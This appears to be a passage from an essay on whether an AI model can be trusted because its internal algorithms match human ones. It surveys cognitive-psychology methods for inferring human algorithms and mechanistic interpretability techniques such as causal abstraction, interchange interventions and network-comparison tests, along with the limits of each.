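Biologists have a head start on that list because related species inherited much of their machinery from a common ancestor, and biologists know that evolution has preserved some parts and altered others. Yeast has two counterparts of the human gene for the enzyme that statins block, and its version of the cholesterol pathway is similar enough that researchers have used yeast to study the drugs' side effects on cells. Detoxifying enzymes, by contrast, have evolved rapidly in mammals, so a toxicologist studying a new poison has good reason to compare them early. Biologists can also draw on a long record of research. Eaton and colleagues count more than 15,000 publications on aflatoxins, nearly 8,000 of them on how bodies process aflatoxin B1.

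A trained network shares no ancestor with people. Even if it learned from human writing, training rewarded it for matching the text and did not directly constrain the stages in between. We therefore have no general reason to expect a given human stage to have a counterpart in the network, or to expect some stages to be more alike than others. Findings about one network also may not apply to another. Morrison and colleagues trained 100 small networks on the same function and found signs of two different algorithms among them. Versions of a single network that have had a little further training are more like related species, so a list drawn up for one is more likely to be useful for the others.

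The training objective can partly replace ancestry. McCoy and colleagues used it to predict that language models would do worse when the right answer was a rare piece of text, so rare answers belong on the list for any model trained that way. Vision researchers could add a network's reliance on texture. These entries describe types of input on which behaviour differs, but Steel's method also requires knowing at which stage the difference arises, which means looking inside the network.

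Even between mammals, the lists have had serious gaps. Nobody expected the rat liver to cancel out a statin's effect, and the researchers who tested TGN1412 had compared the receptor that seemed to matter most. Drug regulators allow for such gaps by requiring less evidence to reject a drug than to approve it, and reasonable suspicion that it harms people can be enough to reject it. The council could do the same. If the model misjudged even a few of the imaginary flood letters, the council would have good reason to send the real ones to an officer. But a model that passed every check on the list might still differ from the officers in a way nobody had thought to include.

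## How much is known about the algorithms people use

The council's parking officers would struggle to write down how they decide whether a driver could reasonably have moved a car. To show that a language model decides by the same steps, the council would need either a description of the officers' steps or a way to compare the model with the officers without such a description. Psychologists have been trying to describe such steps since the nineteenth century, with some success, but they have no agreed description for most of the judgments that people would like to hand over to AI systems.

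### Times, mistakes and thinking aloud

Psychologists cannot watch a person's mental steps directly, so they look for side effects. For example, a cashier who counts on her fingers takes longer over 8 + 9 than over 2 + 3, and psychologists can infer her method from the delay. Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, follows Pylyshyn in dividing this evidence into three kinds: how hard different problems are, which mistakes people make, and what intermediate states they pass through.

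Response times are the usual measure of difficulty. In 1966, Saul Sternberg had people memorise a short list of digits, then showed them a single digit and asked whether it had been on the list. For a list of n digits, their average response time was roughly

400 + 40n milliseconds.

The straight line suggests that people compared the digit with the items on the list one at a time, taking about 40 milliseconds for each. They also seemed to search the whole list even after finding a match. If they had stopped at the match, they would have needed only (n + 1)/2 comparisons on average when the digit was on the list. With six digits, they would have said "yes" after about 540 milliseconds and "no" after 640. But the times for "yes" rose as steeply as the times for "no", and Buller notes that the digit's position in the list made no difference.

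Mistakes can reveal which features people use. Dawson and Harshman studied how people confuse letters in very brief visual memory, and found that they mistook E for F or L more often than they mistook F or L for E. This makes sense if people recognise a letter by collecting its features. An E is a vertical line with three horizontal ones, so someone who misses the bottom line sees an F, and someone who misses the top two sees an L. To mistake an L for an E, they would have to detect lines that weren't there. If people instead judged how much two whole shapes overlap, the asymmetry would have no obvious explanation, because E and L overlap by the same amount whichever one is shown.

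To study intermediate states, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud while solving puzzles such as

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT,

where each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The last column gives T = 0 and a carried 1. A solver who next says "R must be odd" has moved one column to the left, where L + L + 1 ends in R. One who says "E must be 9" has jumped to the column where O plus E gives O. Both can reach the answer, 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970, but by different routes. Newell and Simon turned one participant's remarks into a map of 238 states and wrote a program with 14 rules for moving between them. Dawson reports that the program accounted for about 80% of the map.

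With evidence of this kind, researchers can also roughly compare people with a network when nobody knows the human algorithm. Dawson trained perceptrons, which are very simple networks, to estimate the chance of a reward from combinations of cues. They were least accurate when the signal was the presence of exactly one of two cues and that signal indicated only a low chance of reward. People were also less accurate in the conditions where the perceptrons did poorly, and Dawson proposed the perceptron as a plausible model of how people learn probabilities. But two systems can do poorly on the same problems for different reasons. For example, 98 + 87 is harder than 2 + 3 both for someone who adds in columns and for someone who counts on their fingers.

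### One at a time or all at once

Sternberg's straight line also seemed to show that people don't check the whole list at once. In fact, it ruled out only some versions of that idea, including the one in which each comparison runs at its own speed however many others are under way. Response times would still grow with the list in that version, because the person has to wait for the slowest comparison. If comparisons average 40 milliseconds and an unfinished one is equally likely to finish at any moment, the average time for all n is

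40 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) milliseconds.

For six digits this comes to 98 milliseconds, far less than the 240 that Sternberg's line implies, and each extra digit adds less time than the one before.

Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, points out that the same result could arise if all the comparisons ran at once but shared a limited capacity, so that each of n comparisons ran at 1/n of full speed. Each one would be n times slower, but any of the n could finish first. These effects cancel, so the first comparison finishes after 40 milliseconds on average. The rest share the capacity it frees, and the next finishes an average of 40 milliseconds later. The total averages 40n milliseconds, the same as in a search that takes one item at a time, and the times vary by the same amount between trials. Townsend and others had proved equivalences of this kind for wide classes of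 models by the late 1970s, yet he found psychologists still treating a rising straight line as proof of a serial search.

Other experiments can better distinguish serial from parallel search. Suppose every item on a screen is a target and people have to say whether they see one. A serial searcher can stop after the first item, so extra targets don't change their speed. A parallel searcher will usually be faster with more targets, because each gives another chance of finishing early. Townsend judges that experiments of this type mostly favour parallel search. Getting faster is stronger evidence for parallel search than staying at the same speed is for serial search, because a parallel search that shared its capacity exactly as described above would get no faster either.

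Another test measures how accurate people are when they see five items together for 200 milliseconds, or one after another for 200 milliseconds each. When the items appear together, a serial searcher has only 40 milliseconds per item, whereas a parallel searcher has the full 200 either way. Two studies using this method found evidence for parallel processing.

In pattern-matching experiments, people seemed to compare simple patterns in parallel but complex ones one at a time. Townsend warns that such findings may hold only in conditions close to those tested, because a small change in circumstances sometimes changes the underlying process. An experiment could therefore correctly identify how people handle familiar inputs and still be a poor guide to how they would handle unfamiliar ones.

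### Pictures or descriptions

A similar problem affects claims about representations. In *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, Simon gives the example of deciding whether two lines in a geometrical figure cross. You could prove it as a theorem, solve a pair of equations for the lines, or draw the figure and look. Each representation needs its own process, so we can use behaviour only to test a representation and its process together.

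Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, turned this point into a proof. Psychologists were arguing about whether people store mental images in a picture-like form or as abstract descriptions. In Anderson's scheme, a person encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, a process T transforms it, and a process D turns the result into a response. Now take any other format that preserves the same distinctions between stimuli, and let f translate from the original format into the new one. A rival theory that uses the new format can predict the same behaviour with the processes

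T* = f T f⁻¹ and D* = D f⁻¹.

Read from right to left, T* translates the representation back into the old format, applies T, and translates the result into the new format. The two theories have corresponding steps, so they predict the same answers, and they also predict the same response times if corresponding steps take the same time.

Anderson argued that the rival theory usually has a simpler, less clumsy version. His example is an experiment in which people saw a tilted letter and had to say whether it was normal or a mirror image. On the picture theory, they hold the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotate it in small steps until it is upright, and compare it with a stored copy. On the description theory, they hold a list of the letter's lines, the angles between them and its overall tilt, and reduce the tilt in small steps. Both theories predict that people will take longer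 over letters that are further from upright. Anderson argued that reducing the tilt gradually, rather than setting it to zero at once, is no more arbitrary than rotating a picture slowly.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He alleged several fallacies, including giving description theories equal credit because they could account for data that supported picture theories. This complaint is reasonable when one theory predicted a result and its rival was adjusted afterwards. Anderson had already considered that objection, and thought that image theorists had often found their results intuitive without rigorously deriving them.

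Mimicry matters less for trust than it might seem, because exact mimics predict the same answer to every stimulus, like the two ways of computing 2x + 2. Anderson himself stressed that many models make different predictions, so an experiment can eliminate a model along with all its exact mimics.

### Can brain evidence settle the matter?

One way to choose between mimics is to add constraints beyond behaviour. Pylyshyn's functional architecture, for example, excludes any mimic that needs basic operations people don't have. Anderson considered simplicity and efficiency, but found that they conflicted. A single format for all information is simpler, but separate formats for spatial, verbal and abstract information are probably more efficient.

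Efficiency is also hard to judge from outside. In Sternberg's model, exhaustive search was the more efficient method, although Buller takes it as evidence that the brain is inefficient. Exhaustive search can be more efficient if people compare items quickly but are slow to check whether any comparison has produced a match. Suppose a comparison takes 40 milliseconds and a check takes 100. Searching all six items and checking once takes 340 milliseconds. Checking after every item and stopping at a match takes an average of 490 milliseconds when the digit is on the list.

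In 1978, Anderson thought that decisive physiological evidence could settle the question about images, but he didn't foresee any. Buller argues that psychologists need hypotheses about the brain even to interpret their behavioural evidence. He doubts verbal reports because Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people often failed to report what had influenced their responses. People who had only read about the experiments gave the same explanations as those who had taken part. Ericsson and Simon replied that people can report processes they are deliberately attending to, which would include working through DONALD + GERALD. But even an accurate report leaves out the smallest steps. For example, a solver who says "R must be odd" doesn't say how she recognised that twice a number plus one is odd.

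Buller sets errors aside for a different reason. He defines the problem as comparing theories that all reproduce people's outputs, including their mistakes, so errors can't rule any of them out. But few actual theories fit that well, and mistakes help rule out those that don't.

Buller concludes that response times can decide between two theories of the algorithm people use only if each kind of step always corresponds to the same kind of brain state and each theory specifies which. Suppose that on one theory problem A takes 10 steps and problem B takes 14, and that on a rival theory the numbers are reversed. If people are slower on B, that fits the first theory, but a supporter of the second can say that the ten steps for B run on slower brain processes. Buller still gives response times a role, so he is not claiming that only brain evidence can decide.

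Buller's claim is probably still too strong. He admits that the excuse about slow brain processes becomes implausible if everyone is slower on B every time, though he thinks this judgment already assumes a regular link between steps and brain states. Psychologists can assume such a link without knowing what it is. Townsend's test with extra targets, for example, looks for a speed-up and doesn't depend on how long each comparison takes. The history of colour vision also counts against Buller's claim. Thomas Young proposed in 1801 that three primary colours were enough to explain colour vision, and Hermann von Helmholtz later proposed three kinds of nerve fibre, while admitting that he had no anatomical evidence. Dawson describes how colour-mixing experiments supported the theory, which also explained colour blindness, long before twentieth-century researchers measured the three kinds of cone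 cell in the eye.

Brain recordings are also of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, imagines a machine that records the state of every neuron at every moment. We would not know from the recordings alone how to teach children or treat depression.

### From owls to moral judgment

Morrison and colleagues say that researchers have found few of cognitive science's algorithms by looking for parts of the brain that correspond to their steps. The successes they list come mostly from animals other than humans. One of the clearest is how owls and chickens locate sounds. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. Nerve fibres from the two ears approach a row of cells from opposite ends, so the difference between the two signals' travel times varies from cell to cell.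 A cell responds most when both signals arrive together. If the sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds earlier, the most active cell is the one whose path from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer. The position of the most active cell indicates the direction of the sound. Researchers disagree about whether mammals, including people, locate sounds in the same way.

Another success is path integration, by which a fly keeps track of its position from its own movements. A fly has a ring of cells with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns, like a compass needle. The patch's position indicates the direction the fly is facing, which is only part of what path integration requires.

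The account of simple choices comes closer to people. In a typical experiment, a macaque watches a cloud of moving dots and decides which way most of them are going. The proposed algorithm adds up evidence for each direction until one is ahead by a set amount. If each glimpse favours the correct direction with probability p, and the animal chooses when one direction is k glimpses ahead, it will be right with probability

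1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.6, a lead of three gives 77% accuracy after about 8 glimpses on average, and a lead of five gives 88% after about 19. The algorithm explains both errors and response times, and predicts how they will change if the animal becomes more cautious. Similar models fit human choices well, but the neural evidence that Morrison and colleagues cite comes from macaques. The only case on their list that includes people is feature matching in the fusiform gyrus, an area that responds strongly to faces.

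| Ability | Proposed algorithm | Link to neural parts | Animals or people studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating sounds | Match delays between the ears | Detailed | Owls and chickens |
| Path integration | Update a position on a ring | Detailed for direction | Flies |
| Simple choices | Add up evidence to a threshold | Substantial | Macaques; behaviour also in people |
| Categorisation | Compare with examples, an average or clusters | Partial | People |
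| Planning | Search a tree of possible actions | Partial | People and other animals |
| Language | Build sentence structures, one or several at a time | Partial, with rival accounts | People |
| Moral judgment | Apply rules, weigh outcomes, or both | Little agreement | People |

Psychologists have well-developed theories of categorisation but have argued for decades about which is right. According to exemplar theories, people compare a new item with remembered examples. According to prototype theories, they compare it with the average of each category. Suppose a child has seen two fish of one species, 2 cm and 8 cm long, and two of another, 12 cm and 14 cm long. Either method sorts all four fish correctly. A child using prototypes would put a new 9.5 cm fish in the second species, because its length is closer to that species' average. A child using exemplars would probably choose the first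 species, because the new fish is most like the 8 cm one.

Accounts of human planning usually start with tree search, in which the planner considers each possible action, then each action that could follow it. Morrison and colleagues observe that people invented many such algorithms, including tree search for chess, as aids to thinking before psychologists used them to explain thought. A full search soon becomes unmanageable, since three options at each step give 243 sequences of five actions and 59,049 sequences of ten. An account of human planning therefore also has to explain which branches people ignore.

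Townsend's question about whether processing is serial or parallel also arises in theories of language. Most readers of "The old man the boats" stumble at the second "the" because they have taken "man" as a noun when it is a verb. They may have built one structure and had to start again, or they may have kept both in mind, given the right one too little weight, and needed time to adjust.

Researchers are even further from agreeing on an algorithm for moral judgment. In some theories people apply rules, in others they weigh consequences, and in others a quick emotional reaction competes with slower reasoning. These theories often include little detail about the individual steps. The council could not learn from any of them how an officer decides that a driver trapped by a flood could not reasonably have moved the car.

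The human algorithms we understand best tend to be for tasks where we can say what the right answer is without consulting people. For example, an engineer can check a device that locates sounds against a sound's true direction. We know least about what to match in moral judgment and much of language, where human conduct has to serve as the standard. This is a problem for anyone who wants to justify trusting a system because its algorithms match people's.

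### Different people, different methods

Newell and Simon's program of 14 rules described one person working on one puzzle. Somebody else might have started with a different column. Psychologists often average over many people to remove random variation, but the average can fit an algorithm that nobody uses. Suppose half the people in a memory experiment take the same time however long the list is, and the other half take 40 milliseconds longer for each extra item. The group's average will rise by 20 milliseconds per item, which looks like a fast serial search. In more recent memory search experiments that analysed people individually, some people seemed to search serially and others in parallel.

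Love cites evidence that people's results in many decision tasks depend more on their style of thinking than on their mental capacity. The same person may also switch methods, as most of us would when adding 998 and 457, so even one person may not have a single algorithm to match.

A less demanding aim is to match a method that some competent people use. The council wouldn't mind if the model reasoned like one good officer rather than another, provided both officers' decisions were acceptable. But the council would still need to know the chosen officer's method, and that officer may use a different one for an unusual letter. Researchers who studied only routine appeals would have little warning of the change.

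### Working outwards from the algorithm

Some researchers start from the problem people are solving and work down towards the brain, and others hope to build up from the neurons. Love recommends starting in the middle, with the algorithm. A theory at this level specifies representations and steps, which behaviour and brain data can both test. Love thinks theories at the computational level are too easy to rescue, because a theorist whose prediction fails can revise the assumed goal or environment until the theory fits.

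Love illustrates the approach with SUSTAIN, a model of categorisation that groups similar items into clusters and can form a new cluster after a surprising event. Love and colleagues fitted it to people's choices as they learned a rule with exceptions. People make more mistakes on the exceptions while learning, but recognise them better afterwards. For each trial, the model estimated how strongly a person should recognise the item and how much they should correct themselves after feedback. These estimates matched the pattern of activity in the medial temporal lobes, which are important for memory. An earlier version of the theory, in which some groups of people were less able to form new clusters, also led to correct predictions about ageing. Love treats a correlation between a brain area and a step of the model as only suggestive, since it doesn't show that the area carries out the step.

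In resource-rational analysis, which Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman favour, researchers instead start from the problem and look for the algorithm that would make the best use of a person's limited time and mental capacity. Suppose one of two options turns out better 70% of the time, and a person chooses by recalling past occasions and following the majority. The choice is right 70% of the time with one recollection, 78.4% with three and 83.7% with five. If two extra recollections are worth the effort only when they improve accuracy by at least 6 percentage points, the person should recall three occasions but not five. The analysis also predicts that people will recall more when the stakes rise, which could help with situations nobody has studied.

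Love accepts that capacity limits explain some human failings, but he thinks such accounts miss too much. In some tasks, people do worse with extra capacity or more elaborate thinking. A single quantity, such as the number of recollections, is also unlikely to capture the different effects of ageing, brain injury and distraction. A defender could add further constraints, but would then need to know more about the mechanism, and Love thinks researchers should have started there.

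Others doubt that people use such algorithms at all. Morrison and colleagues report that the philosophers Patricia Churchland, Paul Churchland and William Ramsey regard cognitive algorithms as useful fictions that predict behaviour but misdescribe its causes. On a related view, some of these algorithms, especially Bayesian ones, specify ideal answers without implying that the brain follows any particular steps. Morrison and colleagues accept that these critics may be right, but think that would be a loss, because algorithms could reveal what differently built brains and networks have in common.

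If the critics are right, a network that ran one of these algorithms would match a convenient description of people, not the process that produces their behaviour. The description might still predict people's behaviour well in the range where psychologists had tested it. Morrison and colleagues compare these fictions to Ptolemy's astronomy, which placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. It predicted Venus's position in the sky well enough for astronomers to use it for more than a thousand years. But it also kept Venus between the Earth and the Sun, where the planet could never look nearly full. In 1610 Galileo saw a nearly full Venus through his telescope.

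## Testing which algorithm a network runs

It is easier to test which algorithm a neural network runs than which one a person runs, because researchers can change the network's internal states directly. For example, if they know where a network stores the 1 it carries from the units column during addition, they can change it to a 0 and see whether the answer drops by ten. A psychologist can't do this to a child. But several recent results suggest that even complete access to a network may not settle which algorithm it runs.

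### Circuit first or algorithm first

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) sorts mechanistic interpretability methods into two strategies. In one, called "where-then-what", researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces a behaviour by itself, and then try to work out what its components do. One much-studied behaviour is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". To find the circuit, researchers disable or alter one component at a time and keep those that affect the answer. In language models these are often attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Researchers then measure the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the whole network.

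Even a circuit with zero error describes only how its components are connected, not what each one does. Researchers often try to find that out by looking for the inputs that activate a component most strongly, but this works badly when the component responds to several unrelated things.

In the other strategy, "what-then-where", researchers start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for parts that behave like its intermediate steps. The candidate could be an algorithm that people use, so this is the natural choice for anyone hoping to show a match with people. But Méloux and colleagues know of no systematic method for choosing candidates, and psychologists have few detailed algorithms to offer for tasks such as moral judgment.

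### Swapping one value

Causal abstraction is the relation that researchers hope to find with the second strategy. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the network's internal values always has the effect that the matching change to the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write this as

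τ(L with change I, run on x) = H with change τ(I), run on τ(x),

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. It shouldn't matter whether we change the network and then translate the result, or translate first and then change the algorithm.

Researchers use interchange interventions, or swaps, to test whether a network runs a particular algorithm. They run the network on a "base" input but replace some of its internal activations with those from a different "source" input. They then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the two outputs match.

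Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two statements are both true. The algorithm they propose copies the two inputs into variables V₁ and V₂, and answers "true" only if both variables are true. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0. It has two hidden neurons and an output:

H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

O = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

It answers "true" if O is above zero, and gets all four cases right.

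| Inputs | H₁ | H₂ | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

To test whether H₁ plays the role of V₁, we take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, V₁ changes from false to true while V₂ stays true, so the answer should become "true". In the network, H₁ changes from −0.34 to 0.60 while H₂ stays at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still answers "false". H₁ therefore does not play the role of V₁, even though the network answers every ordinary input correctly.

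The network and the algorithm agree on the other 15 of the 16 possible combinations of base and source, so the interchange intervention accuracy for this variable is about 94%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm's answer is "false" in 12 of the 16 cases, and a network that answered "false" after every swap would score 75%.

The network does keep the two inputs apart, but it spreads each of them over both neurons. We can separate them by rotating the activations:

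Y₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂

Y₂ = −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂

Y₁ now equals the first input and Y₂ the second. If we repeat the swap with Y₁ instead of H₁, the rotated values become (1, 1). Rotating them back gives H₁ = 0.60 and H₂ = 1.28, and the network answers "true", as the algorithm predicts. All the other swaps also give the predicted answers.

In larger networks nobody can guess the right rotation. Geiger and colleagues find it with distributed alignment search, which gradually adjusts a rotation to make the results of swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. They tried it on a network that took four items w, x, y and z and computed whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" were both true or both false. Psychologists use this task to study reasoning about relations, and people might solve it by making the two comparisons first. An algorithm that makes those comparisons first matched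 the network with 100% accuracy.

In a second test, a language model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another that differed from it by a single word. Geiger and colleagues proposed an algorithm that first works out whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", and again found a perfect match. But they then found that they could divide the supposed entailment variable into separate representations of the two words. At that point in the network, the model had stored "dog" and "mammal" but not the relation between them. Swapping in both words has the same effect as swapping in the result of comparing them, so the perfect match was not evidence that the model had already compared them.

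Swaps also depend on the inputs that supply the values. If we replace the carry in 47 + 85 with the 0 from 12 + 13, the carrying adder and the short-carry adder both get 122. Like recording the machines' steps, swapping values between two-digit sums can't distinguish them, because an interchange intervention only tests how a part responds to values that the chosen inputs produce.

### Too many explanations

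Méloux and colleagues asked whether the evidence from either strategy ever fits just one explanation. They used networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They count 56 formulas of limited depth that compute XOR using AND, OR and negation. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true but not both. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

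In one experiment, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly. They searched all its possible circuits and found 85 with zero error. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate so that each gate's value followed from the values of the gates before it. The average circuit had 536 such readings, for a total of about 45,500. When they started from the algorithm instead, they tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map the algorithms' steps onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

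A neuron can be read as computing more than one logical function. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. It computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. Later neurons rule out some combinations of readings, but in this network hundreds remained.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping from an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the benefit levelled off after about four functions. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers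 of a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s.

These totals overstate the problem for comparing networks with people, because many of the explanations put the same algorithm in different neurons. Someone asking whether a network carries digits the way a person does needn't care which neurons do it. The fact that two different algorithms fit the same network perfectly matters much more.

Even that may be harmless here, because XOR has only four possible inputs, and any two algorithms that compute it give the same answers on all of them. Anderson's exact mimics of a psychological theory likewise always predict the same behaviour. Rival explanations become dangerous when they agree on every tested input but disagree on others. The experiments by Méloux and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys and that large language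 models might have fewer explanations, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should demonstrate it.

### When the translation does the work

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, a function that rearranges a layer's activations before researchers look for the algorithm's variables in them. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

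Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under every swap between possible inputs, if four further conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. For each layer and each possible output, some choice of that layer's activations must lead to that output. The network must also have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order. They argue that real networks come close enough to meeting these conditions for the result to matter, but accept that some networks violate them.

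The table adder, which looks up its answers and never carries, shows roughly why the theorem is true. We could still describe it as carrying by using a translation that assigns a carry of 1 to every entry whose units digits add up to ten or more. To "change the carry to 0" in 47 + 85, the translation would send the machine to an entry containing 122, such as the one for 60 + 62. The machine would then output 122, the same answer the carrying algorithm gives when its carry is set to 0, though all the carrying took place in the translation. Because a neural network's activations vary continuously, a sufficiently flexible translation can produce the matching output for every swap.

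A theorem of this kind proves that a map exists but doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps and compared them with rotations. On the task with two comparisons, rotations matched the algorithm well in the first layers of a network but much less well in the third. Flexible maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer, so the weaker match with rotations was not clear evidence of where the network made the comparisons. The flexible maps also scored more than 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

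The researchers found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, on a version of the John and Mary task. They proposed a simple algorithm that chooses the answer based on the order in which the two names appear. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size they tried, and also scored well on two trained models that were too small to have learned the task. These results are experimental and separate from the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. Because the untrained models had learned nothing about names or sentences, the map must have been largely responsible when a swap produced the right name.

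When Sutter and colleagues trained these maps on sentences with one set of names, the maps worked on new sentences with the same names but had low accuracy on sentences with different names. They had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a step that worked for any name. Testing a map on new inputs is therefore a useful check, but the inputs must differ from the training data in the right way, which here meant using new names.

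Researchers who allow only rotations may miss steps that a network represents in a more complicated way, but if they allow any map, they can find whatever algorithm they were looking for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Narrowing the choice

Many researchers would respond by keeping the maps simple. In a rotation or another linear map, each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones, so the map can't do much computing of its own. Some evidence supports this choice. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps became more accurate at about the same time as the model learned the task, while flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start of training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable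 non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do so.

Even a linear map can join causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a step in the proposed algorithm, as *Parasite Features* (2026) shows. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations avoided some of these errors but failed to find meaningful representations in harder tasks. A slightly more flexible linear map could do more, but it was also more likely to find a false pathway. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

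Another response is to demand several kinds of evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that evaluates interpretability claims on five dimensions, and Méloux and colleagues recommend a similar approach that borrows from neuroscience. Suppose someone claims that the council's language model decides parking appeals by judging whether the driver could have moved the car. Researchers could swap the supposed judgment between two letters and see whether the decisions swapped too. They could fit the alignment map to letters about breakdowns and check whether it still worked on letters about illness. They could also disable everything outside the circuit and see whether the decisions stayed the same. A false explanation might pass one of these tests by luck, but it would be less likely to pass all of them.

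*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention without our knowing which part of the network represents which variable. A stricter form of causal abstraction helps by requiring each variable to have its own separate block of the network. This would exclude some explanations, but not if researchers could first rearrange the activations with an unlimited map. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained even when they preferred simplicity and chose the smallest circuits. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation.

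The least demanding response is to ask only that an explanation let researchers predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations to Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the same motions in terms of different quantities. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. A similar argument has already come up in a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics showed that the method's swaps could activate pathways that are inactive in normal use, and so misrepresent how the network works. Its defenders replied, among other things, that the explanations still let researchers predict and change the network's behaviour.

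This relaxed position is reasonable for someone deciding whether to trust a system, because trust requires prediction. But two accounts of a network that fit the same swaps can still disagree about untested cases, whereas Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of mechanics agree about every motion, including those nobody has measured. Researchers therefore have to test whether a network's internal variables help predict its correctness on unfamiliar inputs. Taking this position also means giving up the claim that the system thinks as a person does, along with any argument for trust based on that claim.

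### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

Most of these difficulties arise because researchers have to describe the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without describing it. If the test worked on people, the council could compare a model with an officer without first needing a theory of moral judgment.

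The test assumes that many slightly different networks can carry out the same algorithm. Researchers disable or alter some components of network A that don't affect its behaviour on the task, producing a variant that should still use A's algorithm. They record the internal activations of A, the variant and a second network, B, on the same inputs, and measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If A and B use different algorithms, A should resemble its variant more than B. If they use the same algorithm, B is in effect another variant, and either B or the original variant could be closer to A.

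The researchers repeat the comparison n times with variants of A and n times with variants of B. If s is the number of times that a network was at least as close to its own variant as to the other network, the score, called congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

Suppose n is 100. If the network's own variant wins 105 of the 200 comparisons, the score is 0.95, and the two networks look almost interchangeable. If it wins 195, the score is 0.05.

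Sun and Toneva first tried the method on algorithms they had written. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and then checked it. The other two counted, using the fact that a list of ten numbers with no repeats must contain all ten. They built a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to run each of the six algorithms, and made 100 variants of each transformer with different weights and layouts. Each of the 600 networks was right at least 96% of the time.

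Congruity was much higher between networks with the same algorithm than between networks with different ones. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method could therefore distinguish networks that behaved almost identically, and its scores reflected how different their algorithms were.

The next comparison used two families of real language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the John and Mary task. Earlier studies of circuits had concluded that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 solved it one way and Pythia models of all sizes solved it another way. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model and used 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to a much larger one.

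The evidence from real models is weaker than the evidence from hand-written ones. Models in the same family share a design and much of their training, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The earlier studies' groups match these families, so this comparison can't show whether the similarity comes from a shared algorithm or from shared design and training. Two Pythia models also had unexpectedly high congruity with particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

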